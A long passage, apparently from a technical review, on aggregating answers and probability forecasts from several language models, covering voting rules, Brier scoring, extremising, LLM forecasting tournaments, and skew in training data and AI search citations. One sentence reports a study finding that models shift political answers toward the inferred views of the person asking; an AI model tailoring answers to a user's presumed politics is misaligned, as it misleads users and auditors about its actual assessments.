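4. Choose the answer whose actual share exceeds its expected share.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, with 20% of the votes instead of the expected 8%. The rule works because the informed minority can predict the majority's mistake, while the majority expects little dissent.

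Prelec, Seung and McCoy, who published the rule in 2017, tested it by asking people about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested all five rules on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, drawing 25 answers to each question from each model. The four question sets were factual questions, common-sense questions, forecasts of events after the models' training, and a few very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. No rule consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasts, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. On the factual questions, the surprisingly popular rule scored within about 2 points of a plain majority for every model. On the hard questions, choosing the opposite of that rule's answer was right 80% of the time.

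The rule needs respondents who both know the answer and expect others to get it wrong. Repeated answers from one model don't provide such respondents, because every answer comes from the same knowledge. The models in this experiment also voted and made predictions in response to separate prompts, so no prediction was tied to a particular vote. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are "yes". The rule chooses "no" if the model predicts 90% and "yes" if it predicts 70%, so the outcome depends on whether the model over- or underestimates agreement, regardless of which answer is correct. A pool of different models could contain an informed minority, but the researchers rarely found one.

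Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models give similar answers even when they have no shared facts to draw on. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told models to answer each with A, B, C or D, none of which was correct. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with scores up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 (the agreement expected from each model's overall preference for certain letters) to 1 (complete agreement). So models can agree without sharing any knowledge about the question, but the test doesn't measure how much these shared tendencies contribute to errors on real questions.

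The negative result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The hard set had only 35 questions and the others had 100 each, so gains of several points could have gone unnoticed. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could answer when it was made, which helps explain the scores below 50% on yes-or-no questions. Wrong votes on yes-or-no questions all go to the same answer instead of scattering among several, so it is doubtful that such questions are the most favourable setting for a vote, as the researchers claim they are.

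### Where combining helps

A panel usually beats its average member. In the legal test, the vote scored about 10 points above the models' average and beat 11 of the 15. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* notes that an influential study by Verga and colleagues (2024), which recommended panels of small models as judges, also compared panels with the average model. The average is the relevant baseline for a developer who has no answer key and can't tell which model is best, because choosing one at random gives average accuracy. Once a developer has enough test questions to identify the best model, that model becomes the relevant baseline.

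A vote among several language models sometimes beats the best member if the members are about equally good. Donghwan Kim tried every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best member in 10% of the groups on a broad exam, in 5% on questions about common misconceptions, and in under 1% on questions that require combining several passages. The two weaker members outvoted a correct best member about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one. But most of these groups mixed strong and weak models. When Chen restricted the pool to six models of similar accuracy, a vote among three of them beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

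Repeated sampling works best when someone can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of its attempts. A hundred separate attempts will include a correct program with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and a good set of tests will find it. A vote would probably miss it, because a common mistake is likely to turn up more often. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics and programming to this kind of checking. But voting can help even without a checker. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, a vote among separate answers scored several points higher than a single answer.

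A developer with an answer key can also train the combining rule. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a simple version for yes-or-no questions. Three models can produce eight patterns of answers, and for each pattern the rule returns whichever answer was correct more often on the training questions. If two models are near copies and the third is better, the rule learns to follow the third when it disagrees with the pair, while a majority vote would overrule it. With 13 models there are 8,192 patterns, so most will have few training examples unless the training set is very large.

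The evidence for trained combiners is mixed. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) trained one on features such as the similarity of the answers and each model's past accuracy. Averaged over four tests, it scored 60.3%, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. The study used only three small models and 200 test questions per set, and its account of the data needs checking, since it reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817. With the nine judges, weighting votes by measured accuracy raised the score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) combines answers without training, using information about how the models' answers relate to one another. Its rules beat both the majority vote and the surprisingly popular rule in every combination of models tested, but a developer would still have to compare them with the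 best single model.

### Test the panel against its best source

The following test combines Kim's recommendations with the lessons of the other studies.

1. Collect questions of the type the system will face, in the same format. Inspect the ones that every source misses, since the answer key may be wrong.
2. Divide the questions at random into two halves. Use the first to choose the best single source, the members of the panel, the combining rule and any weights.
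3. Fix those choices, then run the panel and the chosen source on the second half. Include the average member and, if the budget allows, repeated answers from the best source at the same cost as the panel.
4. Count the questions that the panel gets right and the single source gets wrong, and those where the reverse happens. The difference between the two counts is the panel's net gain.
5. Report the error correlation, the share of questions on which every source fails, and the accuracy of unanimous answers. Give the number of questions behind each figure.
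6. Repeat the test when a developer replaces any of the models.

Choosing a panel on one half of the questions and testing it on the other matters because a search through many panels will find one that did well by luck. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, reports 92.5% for the best five-model panel and 90.0% for the best model, but it chose the panel on the same 359 questions and rightly calls the gain an upper bound. In *SLMJury* (2026), even the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best judge by only 0.06 points. Choosing the best single model on the test questions unfairly favors that model over the vote. When Kim chose the best member on one half and tested it on the other, the share of three-model groups in which the vote beat that member rose from 10% to 16% on the broad exam.

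Detecting a small gain takes many test questions. Suppose that, on a 500-question test, the panel correctly answers 30 questions that the single source gets wrong, but misses 20 that the single source gets right. The net gain is 10 questions, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is about the square root of 50, or 7 questions, so a gain of this size could easily be luck. If the two continued to differ on a tenth of the questions, a 2-point gain would reach two standard errors at about 1,000 questions.

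If the panel doesn't outperform its best source, the developer can use that source for the answers and the others to flag doubtful cases. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, which included 251 of the majority's 280 errors. A person who reviewed every disputed item would have had a chance to correct those 251 errors, but would not have seen the other 29, where all nine judges gave the same wrong label.

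## Choose the members and the rule for combining forecasts

Testing a panel requires correct answers to score it against, and a model may have seen the answers to a published benchmark during training. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that forecasts of real events avoid this problem, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Once the outcome is known, anyone can score every member and every combining rule against it, which makes forecasting the cleanest test of whether combining sources reduces error. The questions still need careful wording. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in a 2026 tournament for AI systems.

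### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A third of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved as yes, so a forecaster who answered 33% every time would have been well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

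The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell questions apart in one number. Let *f* be the forecast and *o* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)², averaged over all questions

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing about the event can say 50% and score exactly 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 has done worse than someone who always says 50%.

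Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The first term is due to luck, which no forecaster can reduce, and the second is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance.

### Three forecasts, five answers

Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event. The mean and the median use these probabilities directly. The other common rules first convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the logarithm. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add on the logarithmic scale.

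The odds here are 1.5, 2.33 and 9, and their log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20. These average 1.15, which converts back to a probability of 0.76. "Extremising" means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. With a factor of 1.5, the probability becomes 0.85. Adding the log-odds instead of averaging them is the same as using a factor of 3 and gives a probability of 0.97.

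| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier score if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Average log-odds | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Average log-odds × 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Summed log-odds | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.94 |

The right rule depends on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. With Anderson and Holt's urns, seeing a light ball doubles the odds of the light urn. Three people each see a light ball, and each correctly reports a probability of 2/3 for the light urn. If they all saw the same ball, the group has only one piece of evidence, so the probability is still 2/3. If each drew a ball separately, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. The mean of the reports is 2/3 in both cases, and no rule that uses only the three reports can give the right answer in both.

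Forecasters who share all their evidence may still give different probabilities because they judge it differently. Averaging reduces this noise. Adding their log-odds would count the same evidence once for each forecaster.

In most groups, the forecasters' errors are partly correlated. The average log-odds should then be multiplied by the effective number of sources if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, each forecaster's evidence is equally strong with errors that follow a bell curve, and everyone interprets their own evidence correctly. For three forecasters, this factor is 3 if their errors are uncorrelated and 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5. For a hundred forecasters with a correlation of 0.4, it is about 2.5.

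Summing also assumes even odds before anyone saw evidence. If such events normally happen 80% of the time, the forecasters who said 0.6 and 0.7 must have seen evidence against this one. Counting the starting odds of 4 to 1 once instead of three times lowers the result from 0.97 to 0.66, which is below the plain mean. In such a case, pushing a forecast away from 50% is wrong even if everyone's evidence is separate.

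Log-odds rules are also sensitive to a single confident forecaster. If one forecaster says 50% and another says 99.9%, averaging their log-odds gives 97%, while averaging their probabilities gives 75%. A forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and overrides all the others. A system that uses these rules needs to limit how extreme each forecast can be.

### Evidence for pushing forecasts outward

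The best-known evidence for extremising comes from the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project in a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, which an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, treaties and military clashes. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner describe how the project might extremise a crowd's forecast of 70% to 85%, or one of 30% to 15%.

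In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a version with one adjustable factor. On forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people, it was more accurate than several widely used rules, including plain averages. Because the test has only 69 outcomes, it is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. The project's tournament victories are weaker evidence still, since its winning systems also gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

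In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why a crowd's average forecast tends to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so errors near either end have more room toward the middle. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and two people misjudge the odds by a factor of four in opposite directions. They report 98.7% and 82.6%, and their mean is 90.7%. Averaging their log-odds gives 95%. The other reason also applies to log-odds averages and medians. Each forecaster is cautious because there is much they don't know, but the group as a whole knows more than any one of them.

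By the same reasoning, the combined forecast should be extremised less when members' information overlaps. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 model by Satopää and co-workers in which the right amount of extremising depends on how diverse the forecasters' information is. Forecasts from language models that trained on similar text and read the same news articles may need little extremising. Developers of forecasting systems disagree about whether to extremise, according to a Metaculus survey.

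### What the diversity identity proves

Advice on choosing members often begins with an equation that Scott Page popularised in *The Difference* (2007). For any group whose members estimate a number,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance of the members' estimates from their mean. To prove it, write each member's error as the distance from the estimate to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because the distances to the mean add up to zero.

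In the example, if the event happens, the members' squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.087. Subtracting the diversity of 0.016 gives 0.071, the squared error of the mean forecast. Diversity is never negative, so the mean can never score worse than its members do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves the same guarantee for repeated forecasts by an AI system and notes that the proof does not carry over to averaging log-odds. The forecasts of 50% and 99.9% show that averaging log-odds can break the guarantee. If the event doesn't happen, the two members' squared errors average 0.62, but their average log-odds forecast has a squared error of 0.94.

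The identity does not imply that a more diverse group is more accurate. If a fourth forecaster who says 0.1 joins the group, diversity rises from 0.016 to 0.087, but the members' average error rises more, from 0.087 to 0.268, so the error of the mean rises from 0.071 to 0.181. Recruiting people who disagree can change the average error as well as the diversity. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) mentions forecasting data in which a wider spread of estimates accompanied a larger collective error. The correlation between members' errors is a more useful measure than diversity.

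### The Hong–Page theorem and its critics

Page also claimed a larger benefit from diversity. In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, each solver started where the last one had stopped, until no member could improve the result. Groups of ten solvers drawn at random reached about 94.5 on average, while groups made up of the ten best individual solvers reached about 92.6. The best solvers had similar step lengths and tended to get stuck in the same places.

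Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that one type of solver is better on average than any other, that no type always finds the best point, and that at every point except the best one, at least one type can find an improvement. If we draw a huge number of solvers, allowing repeats, the top performers will all be copies of the single best type and will all get stuck at the same point. A large enough random group will contain every type, so some member can always improve the solution until the group reaches the best point.

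The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has little content, because its "group of the best" is made up of copies of one solver and its assumptions already guarantee that the full set of types will succeed. She also argued that the simulation shows a benefit of randomness, not of diversity. Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, at least for real teams, because a firm that hires its ten best applicants does not get ten copies of one person.

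The simulation holds up better. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer replies that random selection helps in the model because it produces groups with varied step lengths. But Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the result depends on the kind of problem. On the original ring, neighbouring values are unrelated, so a solver's record on one ring does little to predict how it will do on another. On smoother problems, skill carries over from one problem to the next, and groups of the best solvers can outperform randomly selected ones.

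A more basic difference for forecasting is that Hong and Page's solvers can all see the value of any candidate solution, so when one of them finds an improvement, the others recognise it and it is never lost. Programmers with a good set of tests can do the same, but forecasters can't see which of three probabilities is best until the outcome is known. An average therefore mixes good forecasts with bad ones, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to beat the best forecaster.

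### Crowds of language models

Schoenegger and colleagues ran the first well-known test of a crowd of language models against a crowd of people between October 2023 and January 2024. They asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open models, 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They put each question to each model three times and took the median of all the answers. The models' median scored 0.20, and the median of the human forecasts scored 0.19. The tournament had 925 human participants, though they didn't all answer every question.

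The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its sample was too small to establish a tie, because its equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 0.081 in either direction, which is larger than the difference in score between the models' median and always saying 50%. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to. Nobody had picked it out in advance, and its lead over most of the other models could have been luck. Still, the result does not support the idea that the crowd beat its best member.

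The models also shared a bias towards yes, which taking the median does not remove. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own forecasts. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median worked better than letting the model revise, with scores of 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

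Averaging also helps when all the forecasts come from one system, because it removes some of the noise between runs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean, the median and a mean without the highest and lowest values all performed much better over ten forecasts than one forecast picked at random. The three methods differed little from each other. Averaging forecasts from one system probably helps less than averaging forecasts from different systems, as is the case with people. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's, although asking the person to start again from a different premise increased the gain.

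### When a trained combiner beats the mean

Douven tested whether a rule that learns from past questions can improve the combined forecasts of 15 models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without searching the web, the models answered questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money on events. The events were already over, and some models might have learned the outcomes in training, so Douven judged the combining rules on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended.

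Leaving out the contaminated questions narrowed the accuracy gap between the small and commercial models. On the original 208 questions, most of them older, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than that of the ten commercial ones. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%.

| Rule, on the 94 clean questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 |
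| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always say 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The logistic regression gives each model's forecast a weight, adds up the weighted forecasts and converts the sum into a probability. Douven fitted it on 160 older questions. Its score is 23% lower than the mean's (lower is better), but the mean did considerably worse than always saying 50% and ranked true statements above false ones no more often than chance. The regression was barely better than always saying 50%, and it beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions. Its lower average came from large gains on some questions, which is what we would expect if it mostly learned to be less confident than the models.

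It learned more than caution, because it ranked true statements above false ones 63% of the time. Douven's explanation is that it exploits differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and at only −0.08 with its accuracy rank. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowers the combined forecast. If one model overestimates the same kinds of events as another but is less informative, subtracting part of its forecast can cancel the shared error. The pattern fits this explanation, though with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could still be chance.

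Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. One formula from the search uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, and it scored 0.243 on the clean questions. This is limited evidence that two well-chosen members can replace fifteen. The formula can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%, so much of its score may come from avoiding extreme forecasts. The 208 questions used in the search also included about half of the clean ones.

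People did far better on the same kind of question. On the original 208 questions, the models' mean scored 0.266, while the market price in August 2025, when the last model's training ended, scored 0.132 (lower is better). No rule for combining forecasts can supply news that none of the models had, and the models in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' failed forecasting test also lacked fresh information.

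Fitted weights did better in a larger study. Peng and colleagues used forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that gives AI systems new questions and scores their forecasts as events unfold. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each containing models that had answered the same questions, and tested whether combining any two weaker models could match the best one in the group. With weights fitted on half the data, at least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups.

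That figure overstates how well the method works, because a group could contain over a hundred pairs and the researchers chose the best one using the test data. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model when the weights were fitted, and 6% did when the weights were equal. The random division into halves could also separate closely related parts of one question, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in just one. This may have made the fitted weights look better than they would on new events. Nearly all the benefit came from the first few members. The share of groups with a successful combination rose from 11 to 12 with three models, and fell back to 11 with four or five.

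### Ten good bots or 274

Metaculus has run the most direct test of which members to choose. In its tournaments, anyone can enter a bot, a program that searches for news and submits forecasts using one or more language models. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) analyzes the spring season, which had 173 bots and 99 questions posed to both bots and professionals.

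Metaculus chose the ten bots for its main team by their results on the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot selected. It combined their yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median. The team's score against the professionals on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

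The ten bots scored −1.25 per question, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier the bot team had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. So small teams beat their best member this time, although the differences among the small teams could easily be due to chance.

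The summer season repeated the pattern. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26, statistically a tie with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. At that score, the large team typically gave about 11% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, such as 62% instead of 70%.

A median protects against a few absurd forecasts, but not against a majority of mediocre ones. Many of the bots were also similar to one another. In the spring, Metaculus itself ran more than a third of them, all with the same prompt. Adding similar bots provides little new evidence and can pull the median away from the forecasts of bots that did better research.

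The best AI systems may now forecast some questions as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in the Good Judgment tournaments. The leading system combines forecasts from several models, and another model then reviews their reasoning. For this comparison, the institute had to extrapolate from forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024.

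Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage prediction-market prices. The company has an interest in the answer, since it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is fair. A system that copies a market price gets the market's accuracy without adding any evidence, and an aggregator that combines that system's forecast with the market price counts the market twice. A developer can check for this by recording the market price at the time of each forecast and scoring both.

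With few settled questions to learn from, a developer should start with the mean or median of three to ten sources that did well on earlier questions. With a hundred or so settled questions, the developer can reasonably fit a single factor by which to multiply the average log-odds, trying a range of values on the older questions and checking the best one on the newer ones. The factor may be below 1, which moves the forecast towards 50%. Douven's models were so overconfident that their average needed a large adjustment in that direction, while Good Judgment's volunteers were too cautious as a group and needed the opposite adjustment.

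Giving each source its own weight takes much more data, and 160 questions for 15 weights is only about 11 per weight. Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If one election decides twenty questions, they should all go into the same half of the test. Otherwise, a rule that happened to favour the winner would look right twenty times.

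## Check which perspectives dominate the pool

The bots on Metaculus's main team were selected for their good past forecasts. Documents and opinions usually enter a pool for other reasons, such as being in English, ranking high in a search or resembling the text a model learned from. Some perspectives may therefore outnumber others many times over before an aggregator combines them. No voting rule can correct this without outside information about who is missing.

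### What gets into the training data

Most language models learn partly from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's collection of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), English usually accounts for nearly half of the pages collected each month, although only about a fifth of the world's people speak it. The collection leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media.

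Adding more languages does not necessarily add their speakers' opinions. FineWeb2, a public training dataset, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia (*FineWeb2*, 2025). Such text can teach a model a language's grammar but very little about what its speakers think of, say, road charges.

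The political mix is also uneven. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) classified the political content of samples from open models' training data. All the datasets leaned left, and the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models. The correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' stances, but it was already present in most base models, which have completed only the first stage of training.

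Later stages of training use smaller and more specialised datasets. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 5.6 million samples for cultural content, such as festivals, customs and local politics. The model detected such content in 65% of the sampled web pages, 12% of a dataset of example answers, 18% of a dataset of preferences between answers, and under 1% of a reasoning dataset, which is mostly mathematics. These figures probably exaggerate the drop. The researchers took about 10,000 pages from each language other than English, so small languages count for far more in the 65% than they do on the web. They also labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the later datasets.

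### Which sources AI search cites

Systems that search the web narrow the pool again, because they cite only a few of the pages they could use. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), OpenAI's SearchGPT cited a median of three sources per answer, while the first page of ordinary Google results had nine or ten.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared how often five AI systems cite news outlets with how many visits the outlets receive, in 76 countries. The study measured concentration by squaring each outlet's share and adding up the squares. The inverse of that sum is the effective number of outlets. For example, two outlets with half the market each give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the inverse is 2. In the median country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as visits for Grok and 2.08 times for Gemini. At Gemini's ratio, if the effective number of outlets were six for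 visits, it would be about three for citations.

Popularity only partly explains which outlets the AI systems cited. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of the 76 countries. The citation rankings of two systems typically correlated at 0.65, while their shared link to popularity would explain a correlation of only about 0.26. A second system may therefore add fewer new outlets than one would expect. However, some concentration is unavoidable when an answer has room for only a few citations, and this part of the study used mostly English queries.

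In a smaller dataset with prompts in many languages, 16.7% of the citations of a country's outlets went to state-controlled media when users asked in that country's own language, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference.

Searching from inside a country doesn't guarantee local sources either. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested three search engines and four language models with web access on questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. When people searched at home in their own language, domestic outlets made up 41.3% of the news sources from search engines, and the share from the models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. For questions in English about a single country, every model drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines did, but for questions in the local language,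 Grok drew on a wider range. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its figures may not hold for current ones.

The amount of skew varies by system. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that one website supplied 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's Chinese-language AI overviews, while the top website in Google's supplied 6.6%. A selection that differs from ordinary search results can also be better. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Google's AI answers were absent from the first page of ordinary results, yet the cited domains were more credible overall than those on that page. A developer therefore has to measure the skew in the system they use by recording the language, country and owner of every source it retrieves.

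### How later training narrows a model's answers

After a model has learned from web text, developers train it on example answers and then on preferences, which are collected by having people or other models pick the better of two answers. Preference training can turn a modest majority among the raters into near unanimity in the model. In its standard form, it is designed to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(rating/*β*), then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

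Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The usual method of fitting a reward model to ratings sets the difference between the answers' rewards to the logarithm of the raters' odds, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The training target is then odds of 1.5 to the power 1/*β*, where *β* sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. With *β* = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model would give the first answer 98% of the time and the second, which 40% of raters preferred, only 2% of the time. Real training often stops short of this target, but it still shifts the model toward the majority's answer.

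Raters also seem to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which raters tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct.

Much of the narrowing can happen before any ratings come in, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training. At each stage they sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

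| Training stage | Reasoning version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preferences | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version learned from examples written by only two other models, which probably explains why it lost variety early. The instruction version learned from a wider mix and lost more variety at the preference stage. Most of the preferences came from models, so the study does not isolate the effect of human ratings. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement.

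### How alike different models are

Pooling several models would restore variety if each model had narrowed to different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested this on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. The researchers collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models and used software to convert every response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then used these lists to score how similar two responses were, with 1 for the same meaning and values near 0 for unrelated texts.

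Responses from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Within a single model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Answers to unrelated requests make a weak comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed responses from the original study and found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8. In one of the original experiments, 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so a smaller effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors for time from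 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would choose it today.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with people and avoids similarity scores by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers about trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an earlier survey. Across the 20 categories that appeared in both the census and the survey, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Among fruits, 14% of people named an orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". The people surveyed were American students around 2004, who each listed several examples, and Parikh used only the first. The gap is still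 wide, and students from one country probably vary less than the public does.

Models resemble one another on political questions too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a policy questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer. All 66 were left of parliament's centre. Nineteen leading models, each from a different family, agreed with one another more closely than politicians from the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%).

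However, when Barmettler gave eight leading models official summaries of 48 referendums, most sided more often with centrist parties than with the left. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result 97.9% of the time, so it may have memorized outcomes during training, which could make a model look more centrist than it is. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right when the person asking seemed to be a conservative Republican. A developer should therefore test for political skew with the questions the system will be asked and the kinds of users who will ask them.

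### Reweighting a report of opinion

A developer who knows who is in the pool can correct some imbalances by reweighting. Suppose a system collects 100 documents about a proposed road charge, with duplicates already merged. The documents might come from two groups, people who live in the city centre (group A) and people who live further out (group B).

| Group | Share of documents | In favour | Share of population | Weight per document |
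|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 40% | 0.57 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 60% | 2.00 |

Support in the raw pool is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. Weighting the groups by their population shares instead gives 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. This is the same as weighting each document by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the pool, as in the last column.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of documents by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 100² / 142.9 = 70, so the reweighted pool is about as informative as 70 equally weighted documents. The 30 documents from group B now carry more than half of the total weight.

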